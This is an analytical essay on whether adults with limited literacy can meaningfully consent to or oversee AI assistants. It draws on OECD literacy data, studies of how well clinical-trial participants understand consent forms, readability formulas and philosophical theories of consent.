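# Can users with limited literacy meaningfully oversee or consent to AI assistance?

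## Limited literacy and the reasoning behind informing the user

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in everyday language and increasingly carry out tasks, such as reading letters aloud, filling in forms, booking appointments and paying for things. The companies that sell them protect users partly through engineering and partly by giving them information. Terms of service describe what the company may do with a person's data, and permission requests list what the assistant would gain access to. Accuracy figures and warnings show how often, or how badly, the assistant can go wrong, and approval prompts hold back an action until the user agrees to it. These are all transparency-based safeguards, which work only if the user understands some information and acts on it. A large share of adults have trouble with this kind of information.

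Limited literacy means difficulty using written text for everyday tasks. Most people with limited literacy, at least in richer countries, can read and understand a sentence but struggle with a form or a two-page letter.

### How many adults

The only internationally comparable test is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Interviewers gave people reading, arithmetic and problem-solving tasks on a tablet. *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a chapter of a 2026 OECD report, counts adults as low-skilled if they score at or below Level 1 (the lowest two of six bands) in either literacy or numeracy. Numeracy is the ability to use numbers in everyday tasks, including percentages and risks. By this definition, 31% of adults in OECD countries have low skills. The share ranges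 from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, and is 37% in the United States.

Because that definition includes adults who are weak in either literacy or numeracy, the figure is larger than a count of poor readers would be. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, the next chapter of the same report, finds that 64% of low-skilled adults are weak in both domains, 20% in literacy alone and 16% in numeracy alone. So roughly 26% of all adults have limited literacy, and about as many have low numeracy. In the United States, ProLiteracy (2025), an adult-education charity, reports that 59 million adults (28%) have low literacy, up from 48 million in the previous survey, and 72 million have low numeracy.

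The share of low-skilled adults has also grown in other countries. Among the 27 that took part in both rounds, about a decade apart, it rose significantly in eleven and fell in two. Some of this reflects older populations and more immigration. When the OECD held age, gender and migration background constant, seven countries showed improvement, but Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic still showed nearly all of their decline.

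UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, measures something much narrower, the share of people who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) explains that some national surveys test this briefly, while others just ask people whether they can. By that measure, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives the adult literacy rate as 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. Somebody who can write a sentence about her day counts as literate for UNESCO but may still score below Level 1 with the OECD, so a country can have near-universal literacy by UNESCO's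 measure while a third of its adults struggle with forms.

### What a person at Level 1 can do with a text

The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills* (2024) places people and tasks on one scale. Level 1 runs from 176 points to just under 226. Adults at this level can find a fact on a single page when the question closely matches the wording of the text, pick out the relevant link on a website, and follow a short text or a list. Most adults below 176 points can still tell whether a sentence makes sense and find a word or number in a very short passage. In one item, respondents read a brief text message from a bank and find how long its identification code stays valid. The item's difficulty is 161 points, which puts it within reach of many people below Level 1.

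In an item at 230 points, just inside Level 2, respondents see a web page with five people's reviews of photo apps and choose what would make one of the reviews more credible. This is the easiest item that requires evaluating a text. On this test, then, questions about whether to believe a written claim start at about the level where limited literacy ends. In an item at 270 points, respondents search a six-page community website for how to order a recycling cart and have to work out that the answer is under Frequently Asked Questions. This task is reasonably similar to finding out how to cancel something in an app.

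The literacy levels are not sharp cutoffs. An adult who scores 200, very close to the median among low-skilled adults, has a 67% chance of getting a Level 1 task right, a 45% chance at Level 2 and a 19% chance at Level 3. Such a person can understand one page and fail on a similar one, so one success is weak evidence that they will manage the next.

The literacy levels are not school grades, so Level 1 does not mean first grade. Adults with the same schooling differ a good deal in measured literacy, because schools vary and because skills grow or fade after people leave school. The field also uses readability grades, which describe texts and are stated as US school grades. They are computed from sentence and word length, so they don't measure who can use a text.

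Low-skilled readers mostly lack speed and reliability. The OECD timed people as they judged whether single sentences made sense. Adults in the middle of Level 1 got about 90% right, while the lowest scorers got about 55%, hardly better than guessing. Readers who must work at each word have less attention left for meaning. Low-skilled adults fall into four groups of roughly equal size: fluent readers (fast and accurate), effortful readers (slow and accurate), surface readers (fast and inaccurate) and struggling readers (slow and inaccurate). These groups would plausibly respond differently to the same safeguard. An effortful reader may understand a two-line prompt but give up on forty pages of terms. A surface reader may finish the prompt in seconds and misunderstand it, yet appear to have understood.

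### Conditions that resemble it

People with limited literacy often have low numeracy too, but the two skills can differ. Adults at Level 1 in numeracy can handle whole numbers, money and familiar percentages such as 25% and 50%, while less common percentages appear at Level 2. In the United States, England and New Zealand, some low-skilled adults read comparatively well but calculate badly. They can find a plainly worded sentence containing "3%" harder than a paragraph without numbers.

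Health literacy is the ability to obtain, understand and use health information to make decisions. The Washington State Department of Health's *What is health literacy?* points out that good readers can lack it, since a person may read every word of a discharge letter and still not know what to do next. *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030*, from the federal disease prevention office ODPHP, gives the US government's current definition, which also covers organizational health literacy, the degree to which organisations enable people to find, understand and use what they need. Under this definition, a leaflet nobody can follow is the hospital's failing too. Definitions of other kinds of literacy could also include organisations in this way.

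AI literacy means knowing roughly what an AI system does, where it fails and how to treat its answers. People who read well can still lack it. A retired solicitor who is used to reading contracts, for example, may mistake a chatbot's fluency for knowledge. Figures on digital skills in general suggest that people can use a technology without knowing its hazards. In the countries that report such data, the UN Statistics Division gives a median of 92% of people using the internet, while only 57% of internet users have at least basic safety skills.

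People can also score low because they are reading in a second language. Among low-skilled adults, native speakers took a median of 5.4 seconds per sentence on the OECD's timed task, and non-native speakers took 7.5. The survey also includes people who spoke the test language too poorly to complete the background questionnaire, 91% of whom were born abroad. The OECD imputed low scores to them based on their background, though 31% had a post-secondary qualification. A good translation might remove most of the difficulty for an immigrant engineer, but it would do little for someone who reads poorly in every language she speaks.

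Mental capacity is separate from literacy. In medicine and law, it is the ability to understand, weigh and use the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Dementia or delirium can take it away, but limited literacy does not, and a person who cannot follow a consent form may understand the same facts when someone explains them in conversation. The OECD cautions that in several countries low literacy scores may reflect language rather than any general cognitive disadvantage. A provider that treats poor readers as incapable will shut competent adults out of a service or hand their decisions to a relative.

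### Noreen, and the difference between consent and oversight

Noreen, an invented user, helps illustrate the distinctions. She is sixty-one, grew up speaking English, and can read short words. She could find the expiry time in a text message from her bank, but she can't read a two-page letter from the same bank. She handles cash easily but gets confused by percentages. She talks to an assistant on her phone, which reads her letters aloud and advises her on her medicines. The company behind the assistant now invites her to let it pay her bills too. She runs her own household, and nobody has reason to doubt her mental capacity.

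Voice output helps a user with limited literacy a lot because she no longer has to decode the text. It does not shorten a letter or explain the word "arrears", and a listener cannot look back up the page. She also learns what the letter says from the system she is supposed to check, so if the assistant skips a line, she has no other copy that she can easily use to catch the omission.

The company's invitation puts two separate demands on Noreen, consent and oversight. Consent is permission she gives beforehand, in this case for the assistant to take money from her account to pay bills. Oversight means watching what the assistant does while it is in use, with the understanding and the power to correct or stop it. To consent, Noreen needs a general picture of the arrangement, such as which bills it covers, what happens if there is too little in the account, and who bears the loss from a mistake,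 though how much of this she must grasp for her consent to be valid is disputed. To oversee the assistant, she needs particular facts at particular moments, for instance that the gas company has charged her twice for March. She might understand the arrangement completely when she agrees to it and still never notice the double charge.

Approval prompts involve both consent and oversight. If the assistant asks her to approve each payment, she is giving permission, but the point of asking forty times a year is to let her catch an error, so the prompts count as oversight. Withdrawing consent is also an act of oversight in practice, because she first has to notice a reason to withdraw it.

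### Four premises

The case for informing users is a reasonable one. Noreen knows things about her life that no company does: which bill she is disputing, which week money is short, how much she minds a stranger's software seeing her letters. A rule made for everybody would ignore all that, whereas a user who has the facts can fit the decision to herself. Informing her also treats her as the person in charge. For it to protect her, though, four things have to be true:

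1. The provider tells the user what matters.
2. She understands it.
3. Understanding it improves her judgement.
4. She can act on that judgement, by refusing, correcting or stopping.

Informing the user protects her only if all four premises hold: the provider tells her (probability *t*), she understands (*u*), her judgement then improves (*j*), and she can then act (*a*). Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises holding, so the safeguard works with probability *t × u × j × a*. If each is 80%, the safeguard works about 41% of the time. It can never be more likely to work than its least likely premise is to hold, and if any premise has no chance of holding, it can't work at all.

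As an invented example, if *u* is 0.3 and the other three are 0.9, the safeguard works 22% of the time. Perfect disclosure (telling a person a fact about a product before or while she uses it) would raise that to 24%, while doubling her understanding would raise it to 44%. In practice, improving one link can also weaken another, since more complete disclosures are usually longer, and length is especially hard on slow readers.

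Any of the four can fail for Noreen. The clause on mistaken payments may be on page eleven, and the spoken summary may leave it out. She may hear it and think "liability" means something she owes. Such a misunderstanding can easily stay hidden, because a person who does not know she has misread something has no reason to ask. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) lists limited awareness of their own skill gaps among the things that keep low-skilled adults out of courses. Judgement can fail even when she understands perfectly. Noreen may know that the assistant sometimes gets medicines wrong but be unable to tell whether tonight's answer is wrong. Or she may realise that something is wrong with the gas payment, then find that she has to fill in a typed form to stop it. If nobody else is around to read her letters, refusing the assistant also leaves her without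 that help.

A failed premise does not always lead to harm. The assistant may pay every bill correctly for years, or the bank may refund a mistake. But the user loses the protection that the information was meant to provide, so her safety depends on something else.

Published information can also protect people who never read it. Journalists, regulators and rival companies read terms of service, and a firm that expects this may write better terms. Noreen benefits from those terms even if she can't understand them. But this protection depends on capable readers having some influence over the company, and it covers only what is the same for every customer. It doesn't cover the answer an assistant gives her tonight about her tablets, which no regulator will check.

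## What patients understand of the consent forms they sign

Of the four premises, researchers have measured understanding the most. Since the 1980s they have asked people who joined clinical trials of medical treatments what they had agreed to. These people should understand better than most, because an ethics committee had approved the form, a member of staff was supposed to explain it, and the decision concerned their own bodies. If many of them misunderstand, a user who taps "agree" alone on a phone probably does no better.

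### Four tests of understanding

Researchers measure what they call "understanding" in quite different ways. Some ask people whether they feel informed, and some give them a multiple-choice quiz. Others ask people to explain the form in their own words or to say what they would do in a given situation.

Suppose a researcher tested whether Noreen understands the company's offer to pay her bills. She might sincerely say that she does, and she might pick "the company can take money from my account" from a list of three statements. To explain the arrangement, she would have to produce the ideas herself, including what happens when the account is empty. Even if she could do that, she might not know what to do when told that the gas company has billed her twice for March and the assistant has paid both bills. Medicine-label researchers use a practical test of this kind when they ask people to count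 out a day's tablets.

In *An evaluation of informed consent comprehension by adult trial participants*, Burgess, Gerber and colleagues (2019) used two of these tests on the same 46 people, who had just joined trials for people at risk of heart disease at a South African hospital. Participants first said whether they understood each of eleven topics well enough. They then described the trial as they would to a friend, with prompts if they got stuck, and two reviewers rated the transcripts. Eighty percent said they understood the risks, but 17% could explain them. For randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, the figures were 50% and 13%. Seven people said they understood all eleven topics, while the reviewers rated one person as understanding them all.

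The gap between what people said they understood and what they could explain was small for the right to leave the trial, which 98% said they understood and 93% could explain, and larger for harder topics. A spoken explanation may underrate people who know something but don't think to mention it, but that can't easily account for this pattern. The study was small and excluded anyone who could not read fluently or had ever repeated a school year, so the gap may well be wider among people with limited literacy.

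Feeling informed is also only loosely related to quiz scores. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults an invented consent text for a minor diagnostic procedure. The average score was 6.8 out of 8, and the correlation between people's scores and their ratings of their own understanding was 0.35, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. People who would have signed the form scored no better than people who would have refused. The researchers recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal e-mail, and about 70% of the sample had a degree. The result therefore applies to confident readers with an easy text, and even they judged their own understanding poorly.

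Quizzes give higher figures than open questions. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of real trial participants or their parents. Studies that used open questions found that a smaller share of people understood the purpose of the trial, knew that joining was voluntary, knew they could leave, or could name a risk. This is probably because a list of answers reminds people of things they would not have come up with themselves and lets them guess.

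Consent researchers seldom test whether people can apply what they were told, although people are told largely so that they can use the information. *Informed Consent and Health Literacy* (Institute of Medicine, 2015) records a workshop at which Rebecca Sudore, a geriatrician, described asking a patient about a US form that records which life-sustaining treatments people want. The patient thought that ticking the box for "limited additional interventions" meant a few days on machines. That option rules out a breathing tube altogether, so a doctor following the form would have withheld something the patient expected to get. Sudore also cited research in which 70% of the end-of-life wishes on record in hospitals differed from what the patients said they wanted when asked. Some of those patients may have changed their minds, so the 70% does not measure misunderstanding alone.

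### What a readability grade measures

Many organisations never test people on their forms. They compute a readability grade instead, most often the Flesch-Kincaid grade, because Microsoft Word does it automatically. The formula uses two averages, the length of the sentences and the length of the words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Many chatbots display the notice "AI can make mistakes", a sentence of four words that average 1.5 syllables, counting "AI" as two. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 3.67, so by this measure a child most of the way through third grade can read it.

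One medical school's template for consent forms includes the sentence "Participation or withdrawal will not affect any rights to which you are entitled." It has 13 words and 23 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 5.07 + 20.88 − 15.59 = 10.4. Another template makes roughly the same promise with "Your decision will not affect your regular care", which scores 6.7. *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability* (Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati, 2003) quotes both sentences. The formula correctly ranks the second as easier, since long sentences and long words do slow weak readers down.

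But the calculation doesn't take into account what the words mean. "AI can't make mistakes" also scores 3.7, and so does "mistakes make can AI". "You may get a placebo" scores 2.9, the easiest so far, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a placebo is a dummy treatment made to look like the real one. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues themselves noted that short but unfamiliar medical terms don't raise the score. The words in "AI can make mistakes" are familiar, but a user who understands the sentence perfectly still doesn't know which mistakes are likely or how to recognise one.

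The measured reading grade also depends on the formula. For a sample of templates from 24 medical schools, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues got an average grade of 10.7 with Flesch-Kincaid and 13.0 with the Fry score. Their larger finding was that, of the 61 schools (out of 114) that had set a target grade for consent forms, only 8% met it in the sample wording they gave to researchers. On average the wording was 2.8 grades above the target. When Paasche-Orlow's team repeated the study ten years later, the templates had improved only marginally, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Considering Literacy while Conducting Medical and Public Health Research*.

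Lowering a form's reading grade usually helps people understand it. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*, a review of consent in intensive care research, describes an experiment in which readers of a sixth-grade form understood significantly more than readers of a form at grade 16. But the gains can be modest. Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, rewrote parts of a consent form for a cancer trial, lowering the grade from 12.3 to 8.2, and tested 192 adults in the US state of Georgia on both versions. The average score rose from 9.2 to 10.5 out of 15. The questions were true/false, so guessing every answer would give an average of 7.5, not far below the score for the original. On the four questions about side effects, the average hardly moved, from 2.7 to 2.8. About half the participants did better with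 the simplified text and 15% did worse. Weaker readers gained about as much as stronger ones, so they were still behind afterwards.

### What trial participants know

In Tam and colleagues' pooled results, participants understood some consent form topics much better than others. The table lists the results for five of these topics alongside Burgess and colleagues' findings from South Africa.

| Topic | Understood, average of pooled studies | South Africa: said they understood | South Africa: could explain |
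|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave the trial | 75.8% | 98% | 93% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 96% | 96% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 80% | 17% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 37% | 20% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 50% | 13% |

Everybody has experience of the topics at the top, such as refusing something or no longer going to it. Few people come across randomisation and placebos outside science. *Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations*, which reports on a trial in Malawi, makes this point about participants with little schooling, who are unfamiliar with the vocabulary of trials. Randomisation is also an odd idea in itself, because a patient expects a doctor to choose the treatment that suits her, and the form asks her to accept that a computer will choose by chance.

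Understanding of risks falls in between, and the result depends heavily on the question asked. Two-thirds of participants were aware of risks and side effects, but only 54.9% could name one. The difference matters for someone deciding whether to join, because a person who knows only that risks exist can't weigh them against anything.

People with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and placebos, to realise they were taking part in research, or to know they could leave. Knowing they can leave matters most for protection, because participants can still do so if everything else has gone wrong. People in low-income countries were also less likely to know this. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients there don't dare to refuse or withdraw because they fear their doctor's disapproval, in which case a better leaflet would not change much.

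*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, an update by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), covers 117 studies and about 22,000 participants. Randomisation and placebo were again the least understood, at 39.4% and 4.8%, while 91.4% of participants understood that they were in a study and 97.5% understood confidentiality. The placebo figure deserves some suspicion, since Tam and colleagues found 53.3%. Wu and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.4% to 5.2%, which is as narrow as a simple opinion poll of about 11,000 people would produce. Tam and colleagues, who allowed for disagreement between studies, had a margin of 38% to 68%. A few very large or lopsided results probably dominate the newer average. The finding that people understand placebo and randomisation least looks solid, because both teams reported it. The rest of the order is less certain, since confidentiality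 ranked first for Wu and colleagues but only in the middle, at 66.2%, for Tam and colleagues. The exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

Tam and colleagues found no trend in understanding over thirty years on any topic, whether they included all the studies or only those since the World Health Organization published its guidelines for good clinical practice in trials. They suggest that people may already understand as much as they ever will, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too noisy to show a gradual gain. The experiments with rewritten forms are evidence against the first explanation, because people who read a better form understand more.

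### Three versions of one form

The best recent experiment of this kind, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of three versions of a consent form. The original, which the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial in 30 countries, had 21 pages and 7,080 words at a grade 10.7 reading level. The medium version had 14 pages and 3,941 words at grade 6.0, with tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. The short version had three pages at grade 5.3 and followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had drafted. Participants were asked to imagine that they were patients considering the trial, then answered 14 questions about the content. They could not look back at the form.

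Readers of the long form got 65.7% of the questions right, readers of the medium form 79.3% and readers of the short form 69.3%. The difference between the long and short forms was small enough to be due to chance. The short form had the lowest readability grade, but its readers scored ten points below readers of the medium form. It left out information, and 14.5% of its readers wanted to know more about what the study would involve.

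Between 93% and 96% of people felt well or very well informed whichever form they read, and 95% did overall. When asked for the drug's most common risk, 31% of the long form's readers got it right, against 68% of the medium form's. So at least 62% of the long form's readers felt well informed but did not know the most common risk. A company therefore learns very little from asking users whether they understood if nearly all of them say yes.

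The medium form neither raised nor lowered comprehension among less educated participants. The evidence is thin, though. Only 125 participants had no education beyond high school, and the researchers split them across three forms, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Education is also only a rough stand-in for literacy. Feinberg and colleagues, using a different form, did find that weaker readers gained. Together, the two studies suggest that plain writing gives weak readers a small benefit at best and doesn't bring them level with everyone else.

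The trial also differs from real consent in ways that could push the results in either direction. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, so they had less at stake than patients would. But the researchers told them the study was about comprehension and put timers on the pages to discourage skipping. Participants couldn't look at the form while answering, so the questions tested memory as well as understanding, whereas a patient can take the form home. Nobody talked the form through with them, and Emanuel and colleagues accept that a good conversation might entirely remove the differences in results between the forms.

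### Speech, and checking that it worked

The obvious remedy for people who can't read the form is to tell them what is in it. Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues (2015), in *Health literacy predicts participant understanding of orally-presented informed consent information*, tested how much people understand from speech alone. They showed 334 adults a 50-second video in English or Spanish, in which a researcher explained an invented trial of a cholesterol drug. Participants then answered six questions and got 3.7 right on average. Nearly 90% knew why somebody might be invited to join. Only 17% of the English speakers and 10% of the Spanish speakers could state the risk of rare, serious muscle damage, which is partly a problem of numeracy.

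People with more education, better health literacy and better numeracy scored higher, even after Ownby and colleagues allowed for general verbal ability. The gap remained even though the explanation was spoken and participants didn't have to decode a written form. Part of it could come from the test, because participants answered on a touch screen and weak readers may have stumbled over the questions. Still, a fifty-second explanation that nobody can interrupt is very similar to what an assistant does when it reads out a notice. Listeners who don't already know what a side effect or a liver test is have to work out the vocabulary while the voice goes on, which leaves them less time to take in the new facts.

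Other researchers repeated the information and checked what people had understood. In teach-back, a staff member asks the person to explain the information in her own words and corrects any mistakes. Teach-to-goal continues the testing and explaining until she gets everything right.

The best-known study, *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (Sudore, Landefeld and colleagues, 2006), had 204 participants aged 50 or over. Of these, 40% had limited literacy according to a test of reading in medical settings, which is a different measure from the OECD's. Staff read a consent form written at a sixth-grade level aloud in English or Spanish, then asked seven true/false questions. When someone made a mistake, staff explained that part again and repeated the questions. On the first pass, 28% answered everything correctly. After the second pass 80% had done so, and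 eventually 98% of those who took part in the process did.

The 28% figure is less bad than it sounds because it counts only people who answered all seven questions correctly. If the questions were equally hard and independent, a person with an 83% chance on each would get all seven right about 28% of the time, so the result is reasonably consistent with the averages of 70% or 80% in other studies. The strict standard is still useful, because an average of six out of seven doesn't show whether the missed question was about the sponsor's name or the chance of harm.

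Participants with lower literacy needed more passes. Because the study had no comparison group, it is unclear why participants' answers improved. The extra explanation, hearing the form twice, or practice with the questions may have helped. The questions were also true/false, so a participant who learned that "true" was wrong could pass next time by answering "false", and some of the 98% may have learned little beyond the answers.

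In *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations*, Kripalani, Bengtzen and colleagues (2008) used teach-back to check what people joining a trial understood. They simplified the documents, explained them aloud and used visual aids, then asked participants to explain eight key points in their own words. About 40% explained all eight at the first attempt. People with higher literacy did much better, even though everyone had received the support that the usual advice on clear communication recommends.

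*"Teach-to-Goal" to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants* (Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues, 2017) reports similar numbers from a harder setting, among 129 people in jail with an average age of 59. Experienced staff read them a fifth-grade form with no time limit and asked nine questions. On the first attempt, 46% answered all nine correctly, while 44% needed a second attempt and 7% a third. Four people (3%) still had not succeeded after three attempts, and the researchers excluded them, though all four had been ready to sign. Without the questions, these four would have joined the study, along with 66 others who had answered at least one question wrong on the first attempt.

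Excluding someone from a survey in a jail does her little harm, but Noreen would be harmed a good deal if the assistant refused to read her letters until she passed a quiz. Ahalt and colleagues also noted that exclusion may remove people with dementia from research that concerns them.

Few studies have tested ways to improve consent for people with limited literacy. One review found only six worth including, with 1,620 participants in total, and only one was randomized. Comprehension was lowest in the two studies that relied on an easier text. The trade newsletter article *Little research done for low literacy and consent* quotes Tamariz, who led the review, on the methods that did better, teach-back and teach-to-goal. But the two successful studies appear to be Kripalani's and Sudore's, so the review is not independent support for them. Each of the six studies also used its own form and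 questions, so comparisons between their results are not very reliable.

The evidence is better for the general population. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 methods tested in randomised trials and found that simpler forms and longer conversations both helped. Few of the trials reported literacy or income, so Nishimura and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to people with low literacy. Longer conversations probably also help the people who find the form hardest, but nobody has measured well how much they help compared with a control group.

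A conversation about a consent form can be short and need not happen in a clinic. Sudore told the Institute of Medicine's workshop about a study in which asking surgical patients to repeat the information back improved comprehension and added 2.6 minutes. In the protocol for a recent trial, *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, staff read the form aloud and repeat the explanation until the person understands, and they may do this by phone or video. An assistant that talks could in principle follow the same steps. But the staff in these studies had no interest in the answer beyond getting it right, and they could hear when somebody was agreeing only to be polite.

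### How long understanding lasts

Nearly all these figures measure what people understood on the day they signed or soon after. Sudore and colleagues and Ahalt and colleagues counted the passes each person needed but did not test them again later. That may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to have an operation tomorrow. But Noreen's permission to pay bills would last for years, and the information about mistaken payments becomes useful when a payment goes wrong.

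In the studies Tam and colleagues collected, the interval between signing and questioning ranged from minutes to five years. After longer intervals, fewer people could name a risk or knew what the researchers had promised about confidentiality, but knowledge of the freedom to leave showed no such decline. These comparisons are between different groups of people, so they don't track anyone's memory directly, but they fit everyday experience. A year after agreeing, Noreen would probably still know that she could cancel the arrangement, but she would be less likely to remember the risks that would give her reason to.

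## Whether valid consent requires understanding

Many people in clinical trials know that they can leave but can't name a single risk. Philosophers disagree about whether these people have validly consented. Valid consent is agreement that makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. If Noreen taps "agree" to the bill-paying feature without validly consenting, the company doesn't have her permission to take money from her account.

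### The argument that most consent is invalid

The studies of comprehension lead to a short argument:

1. A person's consent is valid only if she understands everything the other party had to tell her.
2. Most people who consent do not understand all of that.
3. So most consent is invalid.
4. Anyone who does something that needs a person's consent, without valid consent, wrongs her.
5. So most medical researchers, and most companies whose customers tap "agree", wrong the people they deal with.

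Premise 1 is the usual position in medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent* describes consent as typically sufficient when a competent person receives full disclosure, fully understands it, and agrees voluntarily. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021) calls this the standard view and finds versions of it in the Nuremberg Code and most later guidelines.

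The argument also applies to people who read well. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American patients in cancer trials. In it, 29% wrongly agreed that research had already proved their trial's treatment best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. They add that most people click "agree" on terms and conditions without a second glance, and those people include lawyers and professors. So a company can't use the argument to turn Noreen away unless it also turns away most of its educated customers.

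Some people reject premise 1 because the conclusion looks absurd. Millum and Bromwich observe that hardly anyone has called for trials to stop. They describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts a person must understand before joining a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still misunderstood some of these facts after a second explanation. For several of the facts, over 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. That is some evidence that experts don't really believe premise 1, although people whose field depends on recruiting participants have a motive to be lenient. Others accept the argument and want to change the practice. Gutmann Koch (2024), writing in an American law review, proposes that doctors should have a legal duty to make sure patients have understood the risks, benefits and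 alternatives.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how many items a person must understand. CIOMS, an international body that issues research guidelines, lists 26 items that researchers must tell every participant. If someone had a 95% chance of understanding each item, and the items were independent, she would understand all 26 only about a quarter of the time. In reality the items aren't independent, but clearly almost nobody would understand them all. With a short list the premise becomes doubtful, because about three-quarters of trial participants know that they can leave and that joining is voluntary. The premise also depends on how well a person must understand each item. Millum and Bromwich read the guidelines as asking only for adequate understanding, such as a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

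Premise 4 has exceptions. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer imagined a man who asks to borrow a neighbour's lawn blower. She mishears "blower" as "mower" and says yes, though she would have refused to lend the blower. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) agree that someone can act permissibly on invalid consent if he has good reason to think it valid. But they point out that validity still matters afterwards, because if he had asked to keep the blower, she would have cause to ask for it back. The excuse also requires an honest mistake, which a company can't easily plead if it knows that most of its customers misunderstand an agreement.

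Premise 1 carries most of the weight, and the main theories of consent differ over how much of it to keep.

### Consent as authorisation

The most demanding theory is in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, 1986). Its chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* defines informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A person gives informed consent if she has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to do something. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order, as a child submits to a school principal's spanking, assents to the treatment without authorising it. Someone who authorises an act takes responsibility for it and transfers her authority to the person who will carry it out, and she has to understand that she is doing both.

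Consent can be well informed without any disclosure. For example, a doctor who needs a procedure may already know all about it. Faden and Beauchamp think medicine and law concentrate on disclosure because courts need something they can check.

They distinguish consent as authorisation from consent in an institutional sense, which is whatever satisfies the rules. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old decides to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. More often, someone satisfies the rules by signing a form but authorises nothing, because she has no idea what it is about. Tapping "agree" shows, at most, consent in the institutional sense.

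Substantial understanding is less than complete understanding. In their encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (1995), Beauchamp and Faden reject "full disclosure and complete understanding" because nobody could meet that standard, and reject a bare signature because it makes consent too easy. A person needs to understand the material risks, meaning those a reasonable patient would need to know about to choose among the alternatives. So they would not accept premise 1 as it stands, but a weaker version is still a problem for them, since many readers of consent forms miss even the most common risk.

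### A duty to tell without a duty to be understood

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Gopal Sreenivasan (2007) argues that the standard view, that valid consent requires comprehension, confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. He says researchers have a duty to explain and should hope that participants understand, but it doesn't follow that consent is invalid whenever participants don't. He also objects that the standard view makes researchers wholly responsible for comprehension and would end many otherwise ethical studies.

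Sreenivasan's argument applies to trials that an independent committee has approved and whose benefits to the participant outweigh the risks, even ignoring the value to science. Understanding the risks matters because it lets people protect their own interests, but in such a trial someone else has already protected them. He concludes that an ignorant decision to join should count just as much as an ignorant decision to stay out, which everyone respects. He still requires participants to know what it means to consent and to have a basic description of what will happen to them, such as injections.

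Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials are like this. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that help answer the scientific question but don't benefit the patient. A few studies add no procedures, but their participants are right to think that the care is for their own good, so they don't have the misconception that Sreenivasan wanted to excuse. Extending his argument to all low-risk research would not help, because participants' interests are not already protected in all such research. Bromwich also denies that joining and refusing are alike. Someone who refuses without understanding may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated her rights, whereas if she agrees without understanding, somebody intrudes on her body without permission.

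This reply seems right about medical trials, although a participant in one of the few purely beneficial studies could still be unaware of a side effect, and Bromwich says little about such cases. Sreenivasan's argument is also hard to apply to AI assistants, because it would need something like an ethics committee to find that the arrangement is good for Noreen herself. If the company kept her letters to improve its product, that would be like the extra biopsy, a burden on her that serves someone else's purpose.

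### Consent as permission

In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that medical ethics is misleading when it describes information as something that flows from one container to another, because this hides the people who are communicating. They start instead from the request, in which one person asks another to set aside certain rights in a limited way. They see consent as a way of granting permission and not mainly as a way of exercising autonomy. The request has to be intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. They also argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that making it more specific doesn't always make it ethically better. By these norms, a forty-page document is a poor way to ask for Noreen's permission, even if every sentence in it is true.

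O'Neill warned in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that informed consent gives only limited justification, and perhaps even less where new technologies store and handle personal data.

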